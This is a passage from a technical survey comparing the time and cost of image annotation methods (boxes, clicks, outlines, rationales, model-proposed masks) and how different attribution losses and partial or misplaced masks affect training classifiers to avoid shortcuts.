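| Scribble | 10.9 s per object | Bearman and colleagues |
| Box, four clicks | 7.0 s | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Box, dragged | 25.5 s (median), 50.8 s (mean) | Su and colleagues |
| Outline | 79 s | Lin and colleagues |

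Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk made all of these annotations except the class labels, for which the earlier estimate is a rule of thumb.

### Averages, medians and rejected boxes

The average time to draw a box by dragging is twice the median because a minority of workers took very long. They may have taken a break or switched to another task. Whether the figure is an average or a median matters less than whether it includes checking and redrawing.

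In the system that Su and colleagues built, a second worker judged each box and sent bad ones back. The second workers accepted only 62.2% of 6,861 boxes. If d is the time to draw a box, q the time to check it and a the share accepted, an accepted box costs

$$
c = \frac{d + q}{a}
$$

With average times of 50.8 seconds for drawing and 21.9 seconds for checking, c is 117 seconds. With the median times of 25.5 and 9.0 seconds, it is 55 seconds. The time counted for one box therefore ranges from 25.5 seconds, the median for drawing alone, to 117 seconds, the value of c based on averages. Checking for objects that nobody has boxed adds 15.3 seconds on average.

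Su and colleagues report a total of 88.0 seconds per box, which includes both checks but no redrawing. They compare this with at least 116.9 seconds for a system in which two workers draw every box independently and must agree. With redrawing, their system takes about 132 seconds. The alternative would also need redrawing whenever the two workers disagreed, so it may still be slower, but the published time saving is uncertain.

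The claim that four clicks are five times faster than dragging a box also depends on which steps are counted. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare their 7.0 seconds with 34.5 seconds, the sum of the median times for drawing and checking. Compared with drawing alone, four clicks are 3.6 times faster.

The 79 seconds for an outline doesn't include checking. One worker drew each COCO outline, and three to five others then judged it. If each judgment took 9.0 seconds, the median for checking a box, the checks would add 27 to 45 seconds, for a total of 106 to 124 seconds before any redrawing. Each object's outline in another dataset, SBD, combines outlines from five people, and Papadopoulos and colleagues put the annotation time at 315 seconds per object.

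Prices include similar extras. Papadopoulos and colleagues paid $0.15 for ten images, or about $7.70 an hour. At that rate, the 14.3 hours of clicking on VOC 2007 would cost $110, but they paid $147. One image in every batch of ten was a hidden test with a known answer, which raises the cost to about $122, and a 20% platform fee would explain the rest. The total came to about two cents per usable box, a third more than the clicking time alone would cost.

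### What labelling has already paid for

Explanation supervision usually adds masks to images that already have class labels, so comparisons that include labelling effort understate the relative difference between low-effort and high-effort masks.

Bearman and colleagues estimate that annotating one VOC image takes 22.1 seconds with points and 239.7 seconds with outlines, about 11 times as long. Both totals include 18.5 seconds for ruling out absent classes. If a team already has the class labels, points add only 3.6 seconds and outlines add 221.2 seconds, about 61 times as long.

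The same effect appears with boxes on COCO. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) divides the annotation time per object into 28.8 seconds for labelling, 14.4 for locating, and either 7.0 for a box or 79.2 for an outline. From scratch, an outline takes 2.4 times as long as a box. If the labels and locations already exist, it takes 11 times as long.

Most teams fall between these two cases. They know from a label that an image contains a dog, but an annotator still has to find it. Adding the full 14.4 seconds for the search gives a ratio of 4.4, although that figure is high because eight workers searched each COCO image. A single obvious object takes about a second to find, and the four-click time already includes that search.

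The choice between kinds of annotation depends on how much information each one carries as well as how long it takes to make. Bearman and colleagues found that segmentation models trained with point annotations were more accurate than models trained with labels, scribbles or outlines that took the same total time to collect, by 2.7 to 20.8 points of mean IoU. For explanation supervision, the corresponding test would compare worst-group accuracy after equal annotation time.

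### Outlines that a model draws first

A segmentation model can propose an outline for a person to accept, correct or reject. *Affordance2Action* (2026), a project on robot manipulation, timed this review on 500-mask samples of object parts. In one setting, reviewers accepted 76.6% of the masks, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%, averaging 4.5 seconds per mask. In a harder setting, they corrected 30.2% and rejected 4.4%, averaging 10.4 seconds. Drawing a mask from scratch took about 90 seconds. Redrawing every rejected mask by hand would raise the averages to about 6.5 and 14.4 seconds.

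Quick approval can let through poor annotations. In an older comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a system in which people only verified boxes proposed by a learning algorithm. This took 4.5 seconds per object, less time than drawing a box with four clicks, but only 81% of the system's boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box, compared with 97% of the clicked boxes.

Some reported savings rest on an estimate of the manual time. *TAU-Bench* (2026), a video dataset, used a model to outline objects through 1,454 stretches of video. Annotators accepted 880 of these tracks and repaired the other 574. The repairs took 52.1 hours, while drawing all 1,454 tracks by hand was estimated to take 132.1 hours. Both figures work out to 327 seconds per track, so the estimate seems to be based on drawing a track taking as long as repairing one. If so, the reported saving of 60.5% is just the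 share of tracks accepted without repair. The true saving is larger if drawing a track takes longer than repairing one. However, the 52.1 hours are for repairs, and three annotators also had to inspect the tracks.

The largest set of timings comes from *SAM 3* (2025), which describes a Meta model that outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase, such as a type of food. The paper compares annotation times with and without "AI verifiers", models that replace humans in judging whether proposed masks are good and complete. The verifiers cut the average human time per phrase from 50 to 23 seconds, but more than three quarters of the saving came from the 88.5% of phrases that named something not in the image. The time for these phrases fell from 30 to 6 seconds, while the time for phrases that did match something fell from 207 to 152 seconds. Explanation supervision needs masks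 of things that are present, so the 27% reduction for matching phrases is the more relevant figure. These times are per phrase, and one phrase can cover many objects.

On video, model proposals raised the annotation time per phrase from 2,307 to 3,221 seconds, partly because they drew attention to objects that annotators working alone had missed. The time per tracked object also rose, by about 27%. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which processes all the tracked objects together instead of one at a time. This saves computing time, but the annotator still has to check the result.

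*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews timing studies of this kind and finds that many change several things at once. In one, twelve people corrected twenty images each and needed 24 seconds per image with a new feedback tool, 54 with corrective clicks and 95 when marking pixels. The tool changed the editing, the type of feedback and the way corrections spread to other images, so the study doesn't show which change saved the time. In another, annotating a surgical video took 6.34 minutes by hand, 3.56 with a model that annotators retrained as they worked, and 1.60 with SAM 2 (the predecessor of SAM 3), a general model used without retraining.

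### When only an expert can draw

Crowd workers can outline a bird but not a tumour. The clearest medical timing that Sporring reports comes from RootPainter3D, a 2022 system that learns from a physician's corrections. One physician outlined the heart on 933 CT scans. Excluding pauses of 20 seconds or more, the last ten took an average of 122 seconds each with the system's help, compared with 421 seconds by hand.

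The 71% saving applies to the end of the project, when the model had learned from more than 900 corrected hearts. A team that needs only 25 masks would finish long before that stage, so it would do better with a model someone else has already trained, provided one works on its scans. *SAM 3* lists medical terms among the concepts its model handles poorly without further training.

Expert time also costs more per hour. If a physician's time costs $100 an hour, outlining a heart by hand costs $11.70, nearly seventy times the 17 cents for a COCO-style outline at the 2017 crowd rate. The longer drawing time explains only a factor of five.

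Eye tracking requires no drawing, and Papadopoulos and colleagues mention it as one of the substitutes for boxes that researchers have tried. A radiologist who reads a scan for a diagnosis already looks at the relevant regions, so recording the gaze adds almost nothing to c, and nearly all the cost is in F, the equipment and its calibration. It adds more to c for an archive of already diagnosed scans, because someone would have to read every scan again. The gaze record also includes regions that the radiologist examined and dismissed, so it gives a rougher mask than an outline.

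### Highlighting a rationale

In text, the equivalent of a mask is a rationale, the words or phrases that an annotator highlights as the reason for a label. Studies differ widely on how much time rationales add to labelling. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed annotators on film reviews and found that a label with rationales took up to about twice as long as a label alone. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, collected over 10,000 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers on whether a web page was relevant to a search. Experienced workers who also had to supply a supporting passage took almost no longer.

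Labeling and highlighting share the same reading time, which can explain the gap. Suppose an annotator reads 240 words a minute and takes 5 seconds to highlight a phrase. Reading a 700-word review in full takes 175 seconds, but the annotator may be sure of the label halfway through, after 88 seconds. Highlighting one supporting phrase at that point adds 6%. If the task is to highlight every supporting phrase and there are eight, the annotator must read to the end and spend 40 seconds highlighting. That takes 215 seconds in total, about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone. The reading speed and highlighting time are assumptions, but the example shows that the instructions alone can move the ratio of annotation time to labeling time from nearly 1 to well above 2.

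The relative increase in time also depends on the length of the text and the annotator's experience. A 30-word comment takes 7.5 seconds to read, so a single highlight adds two thirds to that time. A newcomer may hesitate over which words count as a reason, while an experienced annotator already has a passage in mind when choosing the label.

Rationales save time only if they reduce the number of documents needed by a factor greater than the ratio. If the ratio is 2, 500 documents with rationales take as long to annotate as 1,000 with labels alone, so rationales must more than halve the number of documents needed. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2008) argued from a small timing study that, for some tasks, rationales are a better use of an annotator's time than more labelled documents.

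An equal-time comparison can be unfair to rationales if the test documents contain the same shortcut as the training documents, because more labels can then raise the score without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues (2022) found in *ER-Test* that training on rationales had little effect on test data similar to the training data but could bring large gains on data from other sources. Equal-time comparisons should therefore include test data from other sources.

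A language model can also write the rationales, but a person who checks them saves less time than one who checks generated masks. A person can judge an outline at a glance, but has to read the document to judge whether a phrase supports the label and whether the model missed others. In the 700-word example, annotation takes 215 seconds, and the model would save at most the 40 seconds spent highlighting. Skipping the check removes nearly all the human work but leaves any errors in the rationales.

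### A budget for 25, 250 and 2,500 images

The table shows what it would take to annotate the three amounts of VOC 2007 data that Rao and colleagues compared. It assumes that the labels already exist and that an image contains 2.8 objects on average, the figure Bearman and colleagues give for VOC 2012. The last row uses the review times from *Affordance2Action*.

| Annotation | Seconds per object | 25 images | 250 images | 2,500 images |
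|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, four clicks | 7.0 | 0.14 hours | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |
| Box, dragged and checked once | 34.5 | 0.67 hours | 6.7 hours | 67 hours |
| Outline by hand | 79.2 | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 154 hours |
| Generated outline, reviewed | 4.5 to 10.4 | 0.09 to 0.20 hours | 0.9 to 2.0 hours | 9 to 20 hours |

At $7.7 an hour, annotating all 2,500 images costs about $105 with four-click boxes and $1,190 with outlines. Compared with outlining every image, switching to boxes saves 140 hours and outlining only a tenth of the images saves 139. Doing both reduces the work to less than an hour and a half. The drawing method therefore matters about as much as the number of images, and a slow method can cancel the time saved by a simple shape. Dragged boxes take an average of 117 seconds per accepted box, including redrawing. Using them on all 2,500 images would take 227 hours, more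 than the uncorrected figure for outlines.

Reviewing a generated outline takes about as long as clicking a box, so whether a segmentation model is worth setting up depends on the method it would replace. Suppose set-up takes eight hours. At the slower review time, the model saves 69 seconds per object over drawing outlines by hand and recovers that time after about 420 objects, or 150 images. Over four-click boxes, it saves 2.5 seconds per object at best and needs about 4,100 images to recover the set-up time, which it never does at the slower review time.

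### Costs that the drawing time leaves out

Many studies of explanation supervision report no annotation time because, as with Waterbirds, the masks already exist. For example, in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, KC and Zhang (2021) penalised gradients using the boxes supplied with 11,788 bird photographs, half of which they used for training. Drawing one box on each training image would take 11 hours at four clicks per box, and outlining the birds would take 130 hours.

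Training annotators takes a fixed amount of time, which can exceed the drawing time for a small dataset. Candidates for Open Images had to draw 800 practice boxes and reach an IoU above 0.84. At 7.4 seconds each, that takes 1.6 hours per person, longer than boxing 250 images. Only about one in three COCO workers passed the training task for outlines. Skipping the training is risky, though. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed their qualification test, the average IoU of the boxes fell from 85.7% to 75.4%.

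Hidden test images add to the paid work. They made up one image in ten for Papadopoulos and colleagues and ten in fifty for Bearman and colleagues, which increased the work by 11% and 25% respectively. A researcher who draws 25 boxes alone doesn't need them, so the overhead per image depends on the size of the job.

For a small job, the largest omission is probably the time it takes to find the shortcut. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five engineers who inspect attribution maps at work. The engineers valued the maps but found it exhausting to look for faults in them without a systematic method. Sun and colleagues built a tool that gathers images in which the model's attention overlaps with surrounding objects and suggests a corrected boundary for each, which reduces searching and drawing.

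Outlining the object instead of the shortcut avoids some of this work, but someone still has to notice that the model has a problem and collect images where a shortcut misleads it. If one engineer spends a day on that, it takes about 60 times as long as clicking boxes on 25 images.

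## Boxes and other coarse outlines

Drawing a box takes about an eleventh as long as drawing an outline by hand, but a box nearly always includes some background. Whether that background does harm depends largely on the loss. Some losses let the model use any part of the box, so the background matters only if it contains a shortcut. Others push the model to use the whole box, including the background.

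### Four losses for the same box

Rao and colleagues compared four losses that use the inside of a box as the relevance mask M. In an image of H by W pixels, let a be the attribution at a pixel and a⁺ its positive part. Let â be a divided by the largest magnitude of a in the image, and let â⁺ be a⁺ divided by its largest value in the image. All sums run over the pixels.

The L1 loss is the average difference between the map and the mask:

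$$
L_{1} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum \bigl|M - \hat a^{+}\bigr|
$$

It reaches zero only if attribution is equally strong at every pixel in the box and absent everywhere else.

Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) also demands strong attribution throughout the box, but it ignores everything outside:

$$
L_{\mathrm{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{\sum M}\sum M \log \hat a^{+}
$$

RRR* extends the input-gradient penalty to any attribution map. It penalises attribution outside the box and demands nothing inside:

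$$
L_{\mathrm{RRR^*}} = \sum (1-M)\,\hat a^{2}
$$

The Energy loss is minus the EPG score:

$$
L_{\mathrm{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum M a^{+}}{\sum a^{+}}
$$

A model can reduce the original RRR penalty by shrinking all its gradients together, as the logistic model did by predicting one half. This does not reduce RRR* or Energy, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the attributions.

RRR* and Energy differ in how they treat faint, widespread attribution. Suppose three pixels inside the box each have an attribution of 1. If one pixel outside also has an attribution of 1, RRR* is 1 and EPG is 0.75. If five pixels outside have 0.2 each instead, EPG is still 0.75, but RRR* falls to 0.2 because it squares each value. RRR* therefore penalizes a compact shortcut more than a diffuse background with the same total attribution.

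### A strip of ten pixels

A strip of ten pixels shows why a loose box affects some losses more than others. The object fills three pixels, a normal box covers five, and an enlarged box covers seven. The table gives each loss for the normal box and then for the enlarged one. Attribution is 1 at the pixels named in the first column and 0 elsewhere, except that PPCE uses 0.01 instead of 0 because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The best possible value is −1 for Energy and 0 for the other losses.

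| Where the attribution falls | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object only | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | −1 → −1 |
| All five pixels of the normal box | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 | −1 → −1 |
| The whole strip | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 3 | −0.5 → −0.7 |
| Only the two background pixels in the normal box | 0.3 → 0.5 | 2.8 → 3.3 | 0 → 0 | −1 → −1 |

The annotator wants a model that attends only to the object. Such a model scores perfectly under RRR* and Energy with either box. Its L1 loss is 0.2 with the original box, because two of the ten pixels are in the box but have no attribution. The enlarged box contains four such pixels, so the loss doubles even though the model is unchanged. To reduce the loss, the model would have to start using background.

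Another flaw of PPCE is that it gives a perfect score to a model that attends to the whole strip. This is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that PPCE barely changed the attribution maps.

The tolerance of the Energy loss also shows in its derivatives. Let I be the total positive attribution inside the box and O the total outside. EPG is then I/(I + O), and raising the attribution at a pixel changes it at the rate

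$$
\frac{O}{(I+O)^2}\ \text{ inside the box}, \qquad -\frac{I}{(I+O)^2}\ \text{ outside it}
$$

The rate is the same at every pixel in the box, whether the pixel shows object or background, and it falls to zero once no attribution remains outside the box. After that, only the classification loss determines which part of the box the model uses.

### Enlarging the boxes

Rao and colleagues tested this tolerance on the VOC photographs by enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. If the percentage applies to each side, a 50% enlargement more than doubles the area of the box. They kept the original boxes for evaluation, so a model could not score better just because its training boxes were bigger. EPG and IoU hardly changed with the Energy loss, even at 50%, but both became markedly worse with the L1 loss as the boxes grew.

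The pattern was the same in B-cos networks, an ordinary ResNet-50, and an X-DNN, which is a ResNet-50 variant designed to compute a more elaborate gradient-based attribution efficiently.

EPG can't distinguish attribution on the object from attribution on the background inside a box. To measure this, Rao and colleagues used the exact outlines available for part of the VOC test set and calculated the share of positive attribution inside the box that also fell inside the outline. On the ten-pixel strip, this share is 1 for a model that uses only the object, 0.6 for one that uses the normal box evenly, and 0.43 for one that uses the enlarged box evenly. In their experiment, Energy gave a higher share than L1 in every network and at both layers.

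The Energy loss does not favour the object over the background inside the box, so the classification loss must account for some of this focus. The convolutional network's shared filters probably contribute too, since weakening their response to grass outside the box also weakens their response to grass inside it.

An enlarged box can include a shortcut but never marks part of the object as irrelevant, so the experiment's result doesn't extend to boxes that cut off part of the object. The experiment also measured only attribution maps and ordinary classification, on test photographs with the same typical backgrounds as the training set.

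### Whether the better map gives better accuracy

Waterbirds-100 lets us compare Energy and L1 by their accuracy on images where the shortcut misleads, but only with boxes of normal size. The table adds L1 and the X-DNN to Rao and colleagues' results with boxes on 1% of the images. It shows accuracy on landbirds over water or waterbirds on land, whichever was lower.

| Network | Where the loss acts | Labels only | L1 | Energy |
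|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | input | 37.2% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| B-cos | last convolutional layer | 37.2% | 34.3% | 41.0% |
| X-DNN | input | 38.6% | 40.4% | 47.0% |
| X-DNN | last convolutional layer | 38.6% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | input | 39.6% | 46.1% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | last convolutional layer | 39.6% | 55.4% | 56.1% |

Energy improved on label-only training in all six cases and L1 in four. But L1 beat Energy in two, and standard deviations across runs reached 10 points. Energy is the safer choice with boxes, but its advantage is less consistent in accuracy than in the maps.

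KC and Zhang used boxes differently in 2021, with separate penalties for the two sides of the box. With g for the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to an input value, their loss for one image is

$$
\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_{\text{in}}\sum M g^{2} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\sum (1-M)\,g^{2}
$$

Setting λ_in to zero gives a penalty like RRR's. The box has no effect when the two weights are equal, because the penalty is then the same everywhere. Like RRR* and Energy, this loss tolerates loose boxes. If a model's gradients fall only on the bird, any box that contains the bird gives the same total penalty.

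They trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs with each of four methods and drew a new box around the strongest gradients in each test image. Localisation accuracy is the share of images in which the model predicted the right species and the new box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one. The saliency metric is lower when the new box is small and the model still classifies the bird correctly from that crop alone.

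| Training | Saliency metric | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.466 | 23.6% |
| Everything outside the box blacked out | 0.396 | 30.0% |
| Equal penalties inside and outside | 0.343 | 30.0% |
| Separate penalties | 0.283 | 34.3% |

Equal penalties, which make no use of the boxes, produced two thirds of the total improvement in the saliency metric. The difference in localisation accuracy between equal and separate penalties means little, because the three runs with equal penalties had a standard deviation of 17 points. The search for separate penalties also covered 196 combinations of the two weights, compared with 14 for equal penalties.

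Separate penalties also gave higher accuracy, particularly on images with small changes designed to fool the network. But the training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the study doesn't show that boxes removed a shortcut. KC and Zhang describe their results as preliminary.

### Shortcuts inside the box

A box cannot correct a shortcut that lies inside it. Doctors often photograph a skin lesion with a ruler beside it, and a box around the lesion can include part of the ruler. In the last row of the strip table, the model relies entirely on such a ruler, and both RRR* and Energy give it a perfect score.

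The L1 loss is 0.3 for that model, slightly more than the 0.2 for a model that uses only the lesion. But it is zero for a model that uses the ruler and the lesion together, so it doesn't remove the shortcut either.

How much room a box leaves for shortcuts depends on the object's shape and orientation. An ellipse aligned with the box fills 79% of it. A straight bar five times as long as it is wide fills the whole box when horizontal, but only 28% of it at 45 degrees.

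On Waterbirds-100, the shortcut is the background, and almost any box around a bird includes some of it. That may be one reason the guided models still relied heavily on the background. Rao and colleagues did not repeat the training with exact outlines, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A shortcut that extends beyond the box is less of a problem than one entirely inside it. If most of the ruler lies outside, the loss penalises attribution on its markings there, and because the filters are shared across the image, the model may also rely less on the markings inside the box. This can't happen with a small sticker that appears only inside the box, touching the lesion.

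When the annotator can see the shortcut, such as a ruler, drawing a second box around it is often enough. The relevance mask is then the lesion's box, minus any overlap with the ruler's box. The two boxes take four clicks, which is still much quicker than drawing an outline. The ruler's box should be tight, because the model is penalised for using any part of the lesion that falls inside it.

An exact outline of the lesion excludes a ruler even if nobody has recognised the ruler as a shortcut. It does not remove ink drawn across the lesion or a colour difference between two hospitals' cameras, because no mask can separate a shortcut from evidence in the same pixels.

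### Scribbles

A scribble is as quick to draw as a box, but it usually misses part of the object instead of including background around it.

In *Human-AI interactive and continuous sensemaking*, Shen, Liao and colleagues (2021) introduce HAICS, a browser tool that displays a network's attention map over an image and lets the user scribble corrections on the map. They report a significant improvement in classification accuracy on one real-world dataset. They evaluated the tool as a whole, so the result doesn't show how scribbles compare with boxes.

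PPCE, the loss that Rao and colleagues took from HAICS, suits scribbles better than boxes. If a scribble covers only one of the object's three pixels on the strip and the model attends to all three, PPCE is zero, because the marked pixel has full attribution and the loss ignores the others. RRR* adds a penalty of 2 for the two unmarked object pixels, and the model's EPG falls to 0.33. A scribble on the object therefore should not serve directly as the relevance mask in those two losses. PPCE avoids this error, but it does not penalize attention to a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

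Scribbling on the shortcut avoids the conflict, because the scribble can then serve as the irrelevance mask A in an RRR-style penalty that does not apply to the object.

### Coarse and fine marks in biometrics

Boxes and outlines show where an object is. In biometrics, annotators have instead marked the features that led them to judge an image genuine or fake. Researchers call these marks human saliency. The evidence can be small and scattered, so these images are a harder test for coarse marks.

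In *Grains of Saliency*, Crum, Webster and Czajka (2024) compared three levels of annotation detail for detecting fake or altered irises and for detecting computer-generated faces. The most detailed annotation was a graded map that averaged several people's marks. They turned each map into a uniform area by giving every marked pixel the same value, and into a rectangle by enclosing all the marks. They trained three kinds of network on 765 iris images and 1,821 face images. The table shows the average AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random fake image above a random genuine one (0.5 for guessing).

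| Human marks used in training | Irises | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.549 |
| Rectangle | 0.887 | 0.589 |
| Uniform area | 0.910 | 0.598 |
| Graded map | 0.898 | 0.629 |

For irises, the rectangle was no better than no marks, and the uniform area did slightly better than the graded map. For faces, all three kinds of mark raised the average, but the standard deviations, around 0.04 to 0.06, are too large to rank them with confidence.

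The loss may explain much of the rectangle's poor result. It compares the model's map with the human map pixel by pixel, so, like L1, it penalises a model that correctly uses two small regions but not the space between them. A rectangle around scattered marks can also cover most of the image, which leaves little outside to penalise. Such a rectangle would do little harm under RRR* or Energy, but Crum and colleagues tested only one loss.

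They also argue that uniform areas would take less work to collect, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Each area included every pixel that any annotator had marked, so it took as much human work as the graded map. For the faces, that was about six maps per image (10,750 maps for 1,821 images). To test the saving, one person would have to mark a single rough area on each image.

In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) varied both the source and the sharpness of the marks. They trained a network to detect fake or altered irises, leaving one of seven attack types out of the training set, and tested it on that type. They measured the share of attacks that the network accepted as genuine when the threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine irises.

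| Guidance | Attacks accepted, average of seven types |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Outline of the iris from a segmentation program | 78.9% |
| Hand-drawn marks, sharp | 80.3% |
| Hand-drawn marks, lightly blurred | 78.9% |
| Hand-drawn marks, heavily blurred | 79.2% |
| Eye-tracking maps, four versions | 67.1% to 69.5% |

Blurring the hand-drawn marks changed the result by less than 1.5 points, whereas replacing them with eye-tracking maps reduced the error by about 9 to 13 points. None of the hand-drawn versions gave a statistically significant improvement on any of the seven attack types, while each eye-tracking version did on three or four.

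Dowling and colleagues suggest the drawing instructions may have contributed. Annotators had to mark five regions, so some may have added unimportant ones to reach the total, and others may have needed more than five. If so, drawing the same five regions more carefully would not have helped.

The iris outlines also failed to help in both studies. In Crum and colleagues' experiments, the outlines gave an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.886 without guidance. Drawing an object's outline precisely is useful only when the evidence has the same boundary as the object, and the signs of a fake may occupy a small part of the iris or lie outside it, such as in the corners of an image taken after death.

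### When an exact outline is worth drawing

An outline can improve on a box only if the training method can use the extra detail. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to 32 pixels of image width. A loss applied there can't separate a lesion from a ruler five pixels away, however exact the outline. The same loss applied at the input can separate them in principle, but input attributions in ordinary networks are noisy and may not benefit much from a more exact outline.

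If training suffers because the L1 loss pushes attribution to be uniform, switching to Energy or RRR* takes no annotation time. Drawing an outline instead of a box also adds little for the time it takes when the object nearly fills its box, or when the shortcut lies well outside the box.

Outlines are most useful when the object is thin or irregular and a shortcut lies in the gap between the object and its bounding box. If the shortcut is compact and visible, marking it with a second box takes less work. If it is a background texture, or if nobody knows what it is, an outline is the better choice.

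The number of images also matters. For 25 VOC images, drawing outlines takes only about 1.4 hours longer than drawing four-click boxes. A much larger set may not need outlines on every image, since boxes on a tenth of the images did almost as well as boxes on all of them.

Annotation takes even less time if annotators draw a box on every object and add outlines only in difficult cases, where something other than the object occupies much of the box. Annotators can flag these cases while drawing the box. With outlines on one object in ten, the average is 15 seconds per object.

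Neither Rao and colleagues nor KC and Zhang compared how accurate boxes and exact outlines make a model on images where a shortcut misleads it. A team can make this comparison itself by drawing both kinds of mask on 25 images, which takes less than two hours, and training several times with each set to see whether the difference in accuracy exceeds the variation between runs.

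## Partial and wrong masks

An oversized box adds background to the relevance mask but still covers the whole object. Annotators also overlook part of a shortcut, skip an object or mark the wrong place. How much these errors harm training depends on how many pixels are wrong and whether the same pixels are wrong in every image.

### Random and repeated errors

In the logistic model, each image whose mask covers the shortcut adds a penalty of λ₁(1 − 2p)²w² on the shortcut's weight w. If annotators miss the shortcut at random in a share q of the images, the average penalty is the same as with complete masks and λ₁ reduced to (1 − q)λ₁. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, so many random misses should do little harm, and a larger λ₁ can make up for them.

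Repeated misses are more serious. Take again a shortcut of two pixels, a and b, that always have the same value. Let c_a and c_b be the shares of masks that cover each pixel, and let s be the total weight the model puts on the two. The model can divide s between them in whatever way costs least, and the smallest possible penalty is proportional to

$$
s^2\,\frac{c_a c_b}{c_a + c_b}
$$

With complete masks, this penalty is s²/2. If every annotator overlooks pixel b, the penalty is zero. But if the masks cover b in one image in ten, the penalty is 0.09s², or 18% of its full strength, and making λ₁ 5.5 times larger restores it to full strength. A few complete masks among many incomplete ones can therefore stop the model from moving its weight to the pixel that most masks miss.

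Penalised evidence works the other way. Let v₀ be the weight that real evidence would have without a penalty, h the curvature of the cross-entropy around that value, and κ the curvature that the penalty would add if every mask covered the evidence. If a share r of the masks covers it by mistake, the weight settles at about

$$
v = v_0\,\frac{h}{h + r\kappa}
$$

With κ equal to h and one mask in ten wrong, the evidence keeps 91% of its weight. If the team then raises λ₁ by a factor of 5.5 to make up for missed shortcuts, the evidence keeps only 65%. Missed shortcuts require a higher λ₁ and wrong masks a lower one, so there may be no good setting for a set of masks with many errors of both kinds.

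A mask that wrongly covers real evidence penalises the model for using it. If the same evidence also appears outside the mask, the model can rely on that copy without losing accuracy. The penalty does the most harm when the evidence is small and appears only once, like a single nodule in a lung. Duplicates also make a mask on a shortcut less effective, because the model can keep using a copy outside the mask.

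### Half masks and misplaced masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested partial and useless masks on Decoy MNIST and its clothing counterpart. Their "incomplete" masks cover half of the correct region, which is the grey square for methods that penalise attribution and the digit or garment for HINT. Their "arbitrary" masks are rectangles of 5 by 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom rows, touching neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network trained on labels alone. RRR-G is RRR applied to Grad-CAM, a coarse attribution map taken from a late layer. RBR multiplies the input gradient by an estimate of how changing a training example would change the model.

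| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: half | Digits: misplaced | Clothing: correct | Clothing: half | Clothing: misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
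| CounterExamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete and correct masks as "nearly on par" for all methods except CounterExamples. This matches their results for RRR on digits, where half masks kept 98% of the gain. On clothing, half masks kept 78% of RRR's gain, which left accuracy at 82.5% instead of 89.4%. Half masks kept at least 90% of the gain in only five of the twelve comparisons in the table, and two of those five were for CDEP, which gained from almost any mask. In the other seven, half masks lost between 15% and 88% of the gain.

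RRR did surprisingly well on digits, given that the half masks always leave out the same half of the square. The network in this test uses filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and the square is only four pixels high. A filter that covers the unmarked rows therefore usually covers the marked ones too, so the penalty weakens the influence of both. A network with a separate weight for every pixel, like the one Ross and colleagues used, would probably lose more with half masks.

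CounterExamples has no such protection. With half masks, every corrected copy still contains half of the square in its original shade, and that half predicts the label in both the original and corrected images. A team that edits images instead of penalising gradients therefore needs masks that cover the whole shortcut.

HINT comes closest to testing the effect of penalising attention to real evidence. Its loss is the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask, so a half mask penalises attention to the other half of the object. On digits this made no difference, perhaps because half a digit is often enough to recognise it. On clothing, half masks raised accuracy by 21 points, while complete masks gave no improvement. Half masks are less correct than complete ones, so this result suggests that HINT's success on these images depends on something other than the correctness of the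 mask.

### What misplaced masks reveal

A mask misplaced on blank pixels should leave accuracy unchanged. RRR passes this check because its gains of 3.3 and 1.4 points are smaller than their standard deviations of 6.4 and 4.4.

CDEP improved accuracy even when the masks were misplaced. On digits, misplaced masks raised accuracy by 17.8 points and correct ones by 18.2, so the position of the mask hardly mattered. On clothing, misplaced masks produced two thirds of the full gain. CDEP ran with a λ₁ of 1,000,000, and a penalty that strong may restrain the network wherever the mask lies. Whatever the cause, CDEP's good results with half masks don't show that it copes well with missing information.

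RBR's average accuracy with misplaced masks fell to 56.8% on digits and 21.0% on clothing, with standard deviations of 39.6 and 24.5 points. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training broke down into random guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. The figures fit that explanation if two of the five runs failed on digits and four on clothing. RBR was also hard to train in their other experiments, where they had to cap its penalty to keep the gradients from exploding. Bad masks could be worse than no masks for a method like this.

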